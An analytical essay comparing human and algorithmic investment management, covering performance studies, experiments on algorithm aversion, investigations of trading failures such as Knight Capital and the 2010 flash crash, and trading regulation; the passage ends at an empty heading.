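Whether hedge fund clients lose money by preferring human managers depends on how those managers perform compared with programs. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014 in *Man vs. Machine*. They counted a fund as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "computer" or "statistical", and as discretionary if it didn't. Macro funds bet on whole markets, such as currencies or bonds, while equity funds choose shares.

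| Yearly average, after fees | Systematic macro | Discretionary macro | Systematic equity | Discretionary equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return above cash | 5.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Return left after adjusting for common risks ("alpha") | 4.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Volatility of what is left | 10.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Alpha divided by that volatility | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

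The two kinds of equity fund earned almost the same after adjustment for the market's rise and other well-known sources of return. Discretionary funds have the higher return in the first row, but about 2.5 points of their 4.1 percent came from owning shares while the market rose, which an index fund offers far more cheaply.

Systematic macro funds earned 3.3 points more than discretionary ones after the adjustment, but their returns were twice as volatile, and the gap could be due to chance. About 1.9 points of the gap come from one debatable step. Many systematic macro funds follow trends, and their returns resemble those of options that pay off when prices move sharply. Such options lose money on average, as insurance does for the buyer, so Harvey and colleagues credit the funds for providing similar protection.

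They also didn't subtract the return on simple trend following, because it wasn't well known in 1996. An investor who can now buy a basic trend-following program cheaply should probably count less of the 4.9 percent as skill. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, but they concluded only that the two approaches had performed similarly.

Studies can also overstate returns by leaving out failed funds. If a fifth of funds lose 10 percent a year and soon close, while the rest earn 5 percent, the true average is 2 percent, but the average among survivors is 5 percent. Harvey and colleagues kept closed funds in their averages. Chuang and Kuan (2025), in *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, also included closed funds, but only those with at least 36 consecutive months of returns, a rule they applied to every fund. They used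 a language model to sort 5,034 funds from 1994 to 2015 and found that systematic funds had higher risk-adjusted returns, including within each type of equity fund. If systematic funds are more likely to close early, the exclusion of short-lived funds could explain part of that result.

Simona Abis studied American equity mutual funds from 2000 to 2017 and, according to the CFA Institute, found that quantitative funds did better outside recessions and discretionary funds did better during them. *Diseconomies of Scale in Quantitative and Fundamental Investment Styles* (Evans, Rohleder and colleagues, 2023) summarizes Abis's theory that quantitative funds can process more information but are less flexible and more likely to crowd into the same positions.

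This is some of the better evidence for human judgment in rare events, but the United States had only two recessions in those years, so the result rests on very few crises. It also doesn't seem to carry over to macro funds. A fund's returns in a crisis may depend more on its holdings than on whether a person or a model chose them. The trend followers in Harvey's sample held positions that tend to gain when markets move violently, while discretionary macro funds dipped at the end of 2008, largely because they owned shares.

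The most recent comparison slightly favors programs. Northern Trust's *Trend Lightly* (2025) reports that AQR, an investment firm, looked at stock managers from 2022 to 2024 and found that systematic ones beat their benchmarks by 0.2 points a year after fees, with less variation between managers. But AQR sells systematic funds, and it excluded managers without returns for the whole period.

Together, these studies suggest that clients who choose a human manager earn about the same after fees, on average, as those who choose a program. After-fee returns can't show whether clients pay more for a person. A discretionary manager who earns one percentage point more than a program before fees and charges one point more would have the same after-fee return.

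Clients have been willing to pay very high fees for a program to invest their money. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Renaissance Technologies raised its share of the profits at Medallion, its model-driven fund, to 44 percent in the early 2000s, when the fund still had some outside investors. Hedge funds have traditionally taken 20 percent. Medallion's returns were extraordinary, so we can't infer what clients would pay for an average program, but they evidently didn't demand a discount for the lack of a human stock picker.

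### Where the money goes

Fund sizes are weak evidence that investors prefer people. At the end of 2014, 31 percent of the hedge funds in Harvey's data were systematic, but they managed only 26 percent of the money. The average systematic fund was therefore about 78 percent as large as the average discretionary one. Harvey and colleagues also found that some hedge fund investors, including some of the world's largest, avoided systematic funds partly or entirely.

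If clients cared only about returns, one might expect the opposite. Evans and colleagues studied American stock portfolios that firms managed separately for individual clients between 1990 and 2018. Among "fundamental" portfolios, where analysts research companies and a manager picks the stocks, the largest fifth earned 1.15 percentage points a year less than the smallest fifth after adjusting for risk. Among quantitative portfolios, the difference was 0.06 points. A program can spread new money over many easily traded stocks, while a team of analysts often has to buy more of what it already owns. Big clients therefore had a reason to prefer quantitative stock portfolios, though the hedge funds in Harvey's data may not follow the same pattern.

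Size can differ for many other reasons, such as a fund's age. Flows, the money clients add or withdraw, are a better test. Suppose a systematic and a discretionary fund with similar strategies both lose 10 percent, and clients then withdraw 12 percent of their money from the first and 5 percent from the second. That would suggest clients are more patient with human managers. The money doctors model predicts this kind of patience toward trusted managers, because leaving one means taking risk with someone they trust less.

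The funds being compared have to follow matching strategies, though. Many investors buy trend-following funds as protection against a crash, and if they sell after a calm year, they may no longer want that protection.

Evidence of this quality is scarce. Gulf News reported that quantitative funds had lost billions of dollars in assets since the beginning of 2018, but they had also performed worse than traditional stock pickers, so investors may just have been following returns. In *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (2022), Itzhak Ben-David, Jiacui Li, Andrea Rossi and Yang Song found that star ratings from the research company Morningstar explain flows across mutual funds in general better than more careful measures of skill do. Morningstar calculates the stars from past returns and risk, whether a person or a model runs the fund. If most investors follow the stars, a four-star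 systematic fund should attract about as much money as a four-star discretionary one.

### Choosing between a person and a program

Experiments can offer people a human and a machine with the same performance, which real funds never quite do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the best-known result "algorithm aversion". In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

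The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants who forecast students' test scores were much more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its predictions. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but needed only a little.

The participants wanted control for themselves, but a fund's clients give up control whether or not a person can intervene. The finding therefore doesn't show whether clients would prefer a fund that gives a person at least a token power to intervene.

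Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle tested that choice directly in *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (2022). Participants chose to tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and showed no strong preference for who had earned them. After a mistake, they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the human manager. They struggled to tell skill from luck in both. This experiment comes closest to a client's actual decision, and it doesn't support the idea that clients pay for people. However, the participants were young adults, who may be more comfortable with software than the typical pension fund board member.

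*Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) studied people who could trade for themselves instead of using a program. The 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three imaginary stocks three times a day for three weeks. They traded alone for one week and with the program for another, then chose whether to use it in the last week. Rising stocks were likely to keep rising, so the best rule was to keep winners and sell losers. Participants trading alone tended to do the reverse, a common mistake called the disposition effect.

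Some participants got an active program that followed the best rule, and others got a passive one that merely stopped them from trading. Some could override the program's decisions and others couldn't. Only 37 percent adopted a program for the last week. Among those who had used one the week before, the option to override it made a clear difference:

| Participants who adopted the program | No override | Override allowed |
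|---|---|---|
| Passive program | 19% | 32% |
| Active program | 41% | 50% |

However, overrides made trading worse. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored each participant's trading from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right, given what one could know at the time). Participants trading alone in the first week averaged 0.02. Those with the active program scored 0.55 if they couldn't override it and 0.32 if they could, so being able to override it removed almost half of the program's benefit. They overrode 22 percent of the active program's decisions but only 12 percent of the passive one's, when they should have overridden the passive one more often.

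Multiplying the gain by the adoption rate gives a rough estimate of the average gain per person offered each design. Without overrides, 41 percent adoption times a gain of 0.53 gives 0.22. With overrides, 50 percent times 0.30 gives 0.15. Allowing overrides attracted more users, but not enough to make up for the gains they lost by overriding.

Luck also affected the choice. Even perfect decisions were right only about 55 percent of the time, because prices moved mostly at random. Of the quarter of participants who did best when trading alone, 31 percent adopted the program, compared with 46 percent of the quarter who did worst. Of those who refused, 40 percent said they did so because they liked to keep control, 25 percent because they thought the program reduced their performance and 18 percent because they enjoyed trading. These are reasons for an amateur to manage their own money, and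 they are little evidence of whether someone who has already hired a fund wants people involved in running it.

### Robo-advice with a person on call

A robo-adviser uses software to choose and maintain a portfolio for each client. Some companies also sell a hybrid version with access to a human adviser, and the difference in fees is roughly the price of that access. In the early 2020s Vanguard, a large American fund company, charged about 0.15 percent a year for its purely digital service and 0.30 percent for the hybrid. A client with $100,000 therefore paid about $150 more a year for the hybrid. Part of this paid for help with matters such as retirement planning, not just the comfort of talking to someone.

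Fiona Greig, Tarun Ramadorai, Alberto Rossi, Stephen Utkus and Ansgar Walther examined a large American hybrid service in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2022). The company assigned advisers to clients more or less at random. They found that which adviser a client had affected whether the client kept the service. Better stock picking can't explain the difference, because software managed the portfolios.

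This is good evidence that some retail clients value a person for reasons other than returns, and also evidence that the person doesn't have to be involved in the trading at all. Software can apparently provide some peace of mind by itself. In the Pisa experiment, 17 percent of those who adopted the program said they did so because it freed their mind, and another 14 percent because it freed their time.

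### What quantitative funds tell clients about human control

In June 2017 Winton, a London firm that had traded with algorithms for two decades, wrote to its clients that it was "neither advisable -- nor even possible -- to dispense with humans entirely". Bloomberg reported that Winton then managed $30.6 billion and had 450 employees. Its managers designed and selected algorithms, and an investment board approved or rejected them. Computers checked incoming data first. When they flagged something odd, people compared it with other sources to work out what had happened.

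Winton therefore promised its clients that people would approve its programs, but not that anyone would look at each trade. It defended this in the letter on practical grounds, saying that computers in 2017 were far from ready to make investment decisions independently. Much of that argument is now weak, because AI systems can do much of the cross-checking that Winton reserved for people. The letter was also partly marketing, and Winton probably would not have written it unless it thought some clients were worried.

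Other managers have advertised their quantitative process. Evans and colleagues quote Amalgamated Bank's description of a quantitative portfolio, which emphasizes a stock-screening algorithm, statistical analysis and "a highly controlled process". They contrast it with Ariel Investments, which tells clients that it has no rigid criteria and whose lead portfolio manager makes the final decision. Some clients probably see a person as a safeguard while others see a source of error, and each firm seems to appeal to the clients it hopes to get. If every client insisted on a human decision-maker, Amalgamated's description would drive business away.

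### Skill, explanations and accountability

Clients who say they trust a human manager more than a program may believe the person is more skilled, want someone who can explain a loss, or want someone to hold to account. Each of these reasons calls for a different kind of person, and a good track record for machines would affect each one differently.

Belief in skill should respond most to a track record, but slowly. A common rule of thumb treats a result as probably more than luck once

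yearly alpha ÷ yearly volatility × √years

exceeds 2. Systematic macro funds as a group had a ratio of 0.44, which would take about 21 years to pass this test. At 0.35, the figure for systematic equity funds, it would take about 33. Few clients wait that long, and the fund will have replaced its models several times by then. In practice, clients judge programs partly by reputation and by a few recent years, just as they judge people. A very good program could settle the matter sooner. With a ratio of 2, a single year would be enough.

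Clients want an explanation most when returns are bad, so better returns don't remove the wish for one. Investors told Harvey and colleagues that they avoided systematic funds partly because the funds were hard to understand and less transparent. A person who explains losses has to know the model, but doesn't need the power to override it. AI systems can already draft a clear account of which positions lost money and why. If their explanations prove accurate, they could gradually earn clients' confidence in this task too, though some clients will still want to hear bad news from a person.

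Accountability is the reason to pay for people that depends least on performance. Firing or discrediting a program wouldn't satisfy an angry client, however good the program's record was. But a client may care more about whether the firm can pay for its mistakes than about which individual made them, and clients can usually sue the firm as well as the manager, since both usually owe them legal duties.

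The retail findings probably apply only partly to the pension funds, endowments and other institutions that invest in quantitative funds. Their staff invest other people's money, so the private anxiety in the money doctors model should matter less. These institutions have also already chosen a systematic fund, so they are unlikely to be the investors most averse to algorithms.

On the other hand, an investment officer has to justify losses to a board, and may feel safer blaming a respected manager's mistake than a program's. Gennaioli and colleagues think institutions face issues similar to those individuals face. Some hedge fund contracts let investors withdraw early if certain named people leave. Such a clause can protect clients who value those people's research as well as clients who value personal contact with them.

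The named person may matter less at a quantitative fund than the clause implies. Evans and colleagues compared portfolios before and after a change of manager and found that the strategy changed less at quantitative funds than at fundamental ones, presumably because the new manager inherits the old one's model.

Clients' preferences also can't explain why Hudson River Trading, which trades its own money, kept adding staff.

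## What investigations of trading failures show about human judgment

A firm that trades only its own money may still want people who can step in when a program fails. Investigations of past failures are the best public evidence of how well people do this, because regulators can demand a firm's messages and order records to work out who did what, sometimes to the second. These decisions can still be hard to judge, because the same action can help one party and hurt another. For example, a market maker that stops trading in a falling market may save itself money but leave everyone else with a worse price.

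### August 2007: similar funds lose together

In the week of August 6, 2007, several quantitative stock funds had unprecedented losses, although the American stock market ended the week slightly higher. These funds buy some shares and sell others short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. They hold similar amounts on each side, so a general fall in the market shouldn't hurt them much.

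Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that someone had quickly sold at least one large portfolio of this kind. They thought the seller was probably a fund with several strategies or a firm's own trading desk, perhaps one whose lenders had demanded more collateral. If the seller owned shares in company A and had sold company B short, it had to sell A and buy back B. This lowered A's price and raised B's, so every fund with the same two positions lost money on both. Some of those funds then had to cut their own positions, which moved the prices further.

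A second paper titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011) used simulations to estimate when the selling took place. The results pointed to a short burst on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m. From August 8, market makers also temporarily withdrew some of the capital they used to absorb other people's trades.

This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The funds' models mostly did what people had designed them to do, but they had no information on how many other funds held the same shares. Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, then the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, as describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation here is roughly the usual size of a day's price swing. If daily returns followed a bell curve, even an 8-standard-deviation day would come less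 than once in the age of the universe. Goldman's estimate of the usual swing must therefore have been far too low for that week.

Managers had to decide whether to override the models and sell. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys recent losers and sells recent winners short. It lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday. Many funds borrowed heavily to magnify such small returns. For a fund that multiplied them by four, the week would have looked like this, ignoring the cost of selling:

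| Decision on Thursday evening | If prices recover on Friday, as they did | If Friday repeats Thursday's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | −7% | −34% |
| Sell half | −16% | −29% |
| Sell everything | −25% | −25% |

Doing nothing turned out to be the best decision, but nobody knew on Thursday that prices would recover, and lenders might have closed down a fund that lost a third of its money. Gregory Zuckerman's history of Renaissance describes the firm's founder, Jim Simons, ordering staff to cut the Medallion fund's positions that week, although some colleagues wanted to trust the models. The fund recovered, and some of those colleagues believed it would have made more money if it had kept the positions.

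If that account is right, the override probably reduced both Medallion's profit and its chance of ruin. Whether that was a good trade-off depends on how much the owners feared ruin, a judgment that a return forecast doesn't settle. The override was less helpful to other funds, since each manager who sold added to the pressure on everyone with the same holdings.

The evidence about who caused the losses is weaker. Khandani and Lo worked largely from prices and fund returns, and nobody has publicly identified the first seller, so we don't know whether a nervous person or an automatic risk limit started the selling.

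### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The joint report of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, starts with a person's decision. At 2:32 p.m., an investment manager set an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a larger portfolio. The algorithm's target was 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

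Under that rule, the program's own sales can lead it to sell more. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass those contracts quickly among themselves and volume doubles, the program sells 9,000, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep them. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

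When the same manager made a sale of this size earlier, people entered some orders by hand, the algorithms accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May 2010 the program finished in about 20 minutes. Human judgment therefore seems to have mattered most in choosing the algorithm, before any order reached the market.

CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) disputed the importance that the regulators gave this one sale. CME, which owned the exchange where the contracts traded, said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. The second figure implies that more than 830,000 contracts changed hands in those 20 minutes or so. But when so much of the trading consists of fast firms reselling to each other, a seller's share of volume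 can badly understate its effect on the price. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) reported that offers to buy these futures and the related index funds had shrunk to 1 percent of what they had been that morning.

At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, which nobody could have arranged by hand in time. Prices stabilized and began to rise soon afterwards.

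People had a larger part in what happened next. Prices of individual shares were now falling so fast that many market makers' systems paused, as designed, and traders had to decide whether to restart them. Some traders feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware", in the words of the joint report. They couldn't tell whether they were looking at bad data, a technical fault or terrible news. Some resumed trading with much wider spreads, and others stayed out of the market.

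Each firm had good reason to be careful, because a market maker that kept buying during a real catastrophe could have gone bankrupt. But when many firms withdrew at once, some shares had no serious buyers left, so they traded at a penny. People's caution reduced their own firms' potential losses but made the fall worse for investors who were selling at the time.

The exchanges later canceled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from those just before the crash. This protected investors who had sold for almost nothing, and it required judgment that people had time to exercise. The drawback is that a market maker that buys during a crash has to worry that someone will cancel its purchases after it has resold the shares.

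### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012, is the best documented case of people trying to stop a runaway trading program. The most detailed account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault began years earlier. Knight used a router program to split clients' parent orders into child orders. In 2003 the firm stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left the code on its servers. In 2005 staff moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order had been filled, and nobody tested it again after the change.

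In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote new code for the router and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second check.

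Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning on August 1. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent emails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. People had plenty of time to use their judgment, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them. An AI system could now read every such message at very little cost, though it would also need to recognize that these mattered and be able to hold back the router.

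When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders. In response to 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million shares per customer order.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up at the opening, in an account the firm used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several other sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position had come from.

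Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. More customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Spread over 45 minutes, the loss is

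$460 million ÷ 45 = about $10.2 million a minute

or $170,000 a second. Knight's staff did eventually stop the router, so without them the loss would have been larger still. But they caused the fault, missed the warnings, reacted slowly and at one point made the problem worse.

The system's size helps explain why the staff were reluctant to turn it off. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, and this one router for at least 1 percent. Disconnecting it would have interrupted a lot of normal business for customers, and the staff didn't know what was wrong. Even so, they would have had to be extremely confident of a quick repair to justify losing $10 million for each further minute they spent searching.

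Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after trading began on Monday. The firm changed that system's controls and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider more broadly what would stop its other systems from sending bad orders. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build the control that the router lacked.

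According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for breaking the rule that brokers must control the risks of their access to the market. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the error had already cost. The risk of such a loss gave the firm's owners a much stronger financial reason to prevent the error than the penalty did, but the error still happened.

### The fall in sterling at midnight

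Just after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the pound fell by nearly 10 percent against the dollar in about 40 seconds, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Bank of England economists Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) used earlier price movements to estimate that traders' sell orders should have lowered the price by 1 to 3 percent. The first part of the fall, 1.8 percent, was within that range. The rest happened mainly because hardly anyone was offering to buy.

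No one has found a fault on Knight's scale behind the pound's sudden fall on 7 October 2016. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, investigated and found no single cause. Its report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), gives significant weight to the time of day and to trades that follow mechanically from a falling price. Some of those trades were stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell when the price reaches a certain level. Others came from firms that had sold options on the pound and had to sell more pounds as it fell to limit their risk.

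The limitations of the staff on duty seem to have mattered in the sterling flash event. According to BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), some staff knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions, and this appears to have amplified sterling's fall. Noss and colleagues add that night staff at some institutions had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk, which may be one reason market makers withdrew.

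Firms staff the night this way for an ordinary economic reason. Keeping experienced traders at their desks around the clock costs several times as much as employing them for one shift, and quiet hours bring in less revenue to pay for them. Giving junior staff lower limits is also sensible. But the algorithms trade the same currencies at midnight as at noon, and the people supervising them at midnight are fewer and less experienced. An AI supervisor could be equally competent at every hour.

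Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined about 30,000 derivatives trades that firms made with each other outside exchanges. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) reports that banks and other dealers cut their trading from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million during the crash. The £32 million figure is an average over a whole day, so part of the drop reflects how quiet the market is at midnight. Spreads were 60 times their usual width. The share of trading done by hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders rose from 35 to 98 percent.

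The data don't separate programs from people, so they can't show that programs stayed while people left. Dealers' quotes also came largely from programs, and asset managers employ many human traders. *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), a speech given three months later by the Bank of England's executive director for markets, described both human and automated traders withdrawing.

An automatic safeguard may also have done some harm. When the pound fell, the futures exchange paused trading in sterling futures. Noss and colleagues point out that some market makers use the futures price to price the currency itself, so the pause may have removed information just when they needed it. A similar pause in 2010 had helped. An exchange can easily see what happens in its own market, but it knows much less about how other markets use its prices.

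The BIS found no material losses at any bank large enough to threaten the financial system. Human caution was again reasonable for each firm but probably bad for the market. The people who did best held their positions for ten minutes, whether or not they had decided to.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader entered the order incorrectly and created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended size.

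Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the trader's $444 billion order, according to the FCA. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which began selling it in portions scheduled over the rest of the day. *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (Financial Institutions News, 2024) reports that the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on several European exchanges by the time the trader canceled the order.

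The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains that a trader's order set off 711 alerts, which the software displayed in a single pop-up window with only 18 lines visible at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the software let the trader override without scrolling down to read them.

Reading each of the 711 alerts for five seconds would have taken almost an hour. A person who sees long lists of warnings about ordinary orders learns to click through them, much as Knight's staff learned not to read their emails. The software nominally left the decision to a person, but it made careful judgment nearly impossible. One line giving the total value of the basket would probably have been more useful than the alerts. A hard block on the total would have been better still. Citigroup had none, and the Bank of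 England concluded that one would have stopped the whole basket.

Citigroup also employed people to monitor trading as it happened, but the FCA called this monitoring "ineffective", according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. The trader who had started the sale was the one who stopped it. That isn't surprising, because the trader knew what the order should have looked like, while a monitor first has to work out whether a large sale is intentional.

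The trader's cancellation is the clearest example in these cases of a person limiting a loss. The algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it had received. It would never have sold everything, because buyers would have run out or other controls would have stopped it, but it could easily have sold many times more. The trader had time to act because the algorithm worked slowly. If it had tried to sell everything at once, canceling a few minutes later would have achieved little. The two British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total for weak controls over four years.

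### How quickly a person can stop a loss

The size of a runaway loss depends roughly on how fast the program trades and how long people take to react:

loss = loss per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to understand + seconds to stop)

A person can press a kill switch in a second or two, but noticing that something is wrong can take much longer. At Knight, the longest delay came from trying to understand the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The table shows estimates of the loss if someone or something had stopped the router sooner, assuming the position grew at a steady pace and Knight lost the same percentage on a small position as on a large one.

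| What stops the router | Time | Unwanted position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit of $2 million | under 1 second | $2 million | about $140,000 |
| A person with clear instructions to stop it | 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| A team that finds the cause first | 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| What Knight's staff did | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

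The early losses would probably have been smaller than this, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price. The position passed its limit in less time than it takes to read a number on a screen, so even a skilled, attentive person could not have replaced an automatic stop. In the second row, a person authorized in advance to disconnect the router without knowing the cause does much better than an expert who feels obliged to find the cause first.

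People still have to set such a limit in advance. If ordinary business exceeds it several times a day, staff will soon raise it or turn it off.

People become more useful once a program has stopped, because the decisions that follow take minutes or hours. At Knight, someone had to decide how to sell billions of dollars of shares without pushing their prices further down. In May 2010, traders had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real before they restarted their systems. These decisions may also require information from outside the trading system, such as what the exchange says over the phone or whether a lender is willing to wait.

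The cases don't show that people make such decisions especially well. In 2010 and 2016 many firms stayed out of markets that recovered within minutes, and in 2007 those that sold late missed the rebound. The canceled order at Citigroup and the earlier, five-hour sale of futures are better evidence for slow human judgment. In both cases, people had time to compare what a program was doing with what they wanted.

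This separation between fast limits and slow judgment also depends on people being slow. Firms use fixed limits, which are crude, because nothing that understands the situation can respond in time. An AI system that could check an order against the customer's request, read the error messages and estimate the cost of stopping might do in a few seconds what takes a team ten minutes. A few seconds would still be too slow to replace every fixed limit, since Knight lost $170,000 a second. But the system would handle much of the period between the automatic stop and the first useful human decision.

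### What investigations leave out

Regulators investigate disasters, so their reports contain very few of the occasions when people prevented one. In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 serious software faults a year, people might stop 950 early, while 49 cause modest losses and one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who read only the investigation of the costliest fault would see people failing at every step, even though people stopped 95 percent of the faults early.

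The same applies to automatic limits. When a hard block rejects a mistaken order, the trader corrects it and nobody hears about it. We know Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion only because they let the rest of the order through. Both kinds of safeguard therefore look worse in the public record than they are, and it is hard to say which is underrated more.

Mistaken human interventions, like successful ones, usually leave no public trace. If a risk manager switches off a strategy that is working properly for a week and the firm earns $5 million less than it would have, the firm has broken no rule and may never calculate the loss. A complete record would include these errors as well as the unreported successes, so it wouldn't necessarily make human supervisors look better.

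The investigations also have a legal purpose that affects what they contain. An engineer's essay on the blog Kitchen Soap, *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, argues that the SEC's order on Knight can't serve as an explanation of the accident. The SEC's task was to compare what Knight did with what the rules required. The order lists what staff failed to do but contains almost nothing about why their actions made sense to them at the time or what they did well while diagnosing the fault. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no trial tested them.

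The essay also warns about hindsight. Once we know that the 97 emails pointed to the fault, ignoring them looks careless. To judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar emails arrived on ordinary mornings. If they received 100 harmless ones every day, ignoring the 97 was reasonable, and the mistake lay with whoever set up the messages. The size of the loss can also mislead us. Copying code to only seven of eight servers would have been the same mistake if it had cost Knight $1,000, but nobody would have written about it.

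These objections weaken some conclusions more than others. The order is poor evidence of how competent Knight's engineers were, but much better evidence that their screen had no automatic alerts and that the router could trade past its account's limit, because these facts about the equipment don't depend on how anyone judges the staff. The case for automatic limits rests mostly on facts about equipment and on simple arithmetic about speed.

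Aviation has a better way of learning from failure than trading does. In the United States, one agency regulates airlines and a separate one investigates accidents, while trading has no independent investigator, as noted in the essay on Knight. American pilots can also report mistakes confidentially, including harmless ones, to a NASA program. Trading firms have much of the equivalent information in their records of canceled orders, triggered limits and uses of the kill switch. But they have little reason to publish it, partly because it would show competitors how their systems fail and show clients and regulators how often.

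## What law and enforcement require of people

American and European rules reserve some of the work in automated trading for people, mostly supervising the programs and being accountable for what they do. The rules don't generally require a person to approve an order before a program sends it.

### American rules on limits, reviews and registration

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule for brokers and dealers with direct access to a market. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, explains that their controls must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that looks like a mistake. In practice firms have to automate this step, and the work reserved for people comes later. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, the firm must review its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive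 must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC punished under Rule 15c3-5, partly for relying too much on people. According to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the SEC charged that Knight had staff watch its financial exposure instead of generating automatic alerts. The SEC also objected that the chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. But it did want more human work on new code, which it said a second person should check.

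Most American brokers also answer to FINRA, the industry's own regulator, which the SEC oversees. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate license, to review all of a firm's securities transactions. At a firm that makes five million trades a day, the principal can't review each one individually. A note to the rule therefore allows a risk-based review, in which the firm concentrates on the trades most likely to break a rule. If software picks out one trade in 10,000, the principal has 500 a day to review.

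The rule also bars supervisors from supervising their own work or having their pay decided by the people they supervise. FINRA makes exceptions where a firm can't comply, for example because it consists of one person.

Some people who write trading programs need a license too. The requirement comes from the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule* (2016) and is now part of FINRA's Rule 1220. Anyone primarily responsible for designing an algorithmic strategy or significantly changing it, or for supervising that work day to day, must pass the same exam as a trader. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer turns it into code, both must register, but the junior developers don't have to. If one person does everything, one registration is enough.

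A firm that buys an algorithm off the shelf still needs a registered person to monitor it. The requirement doesn't cover programs that only suggest trades. FINRA reasoned that developers who know the trading rules would write fewer programs that break them.

### European duties and Britain's named managers

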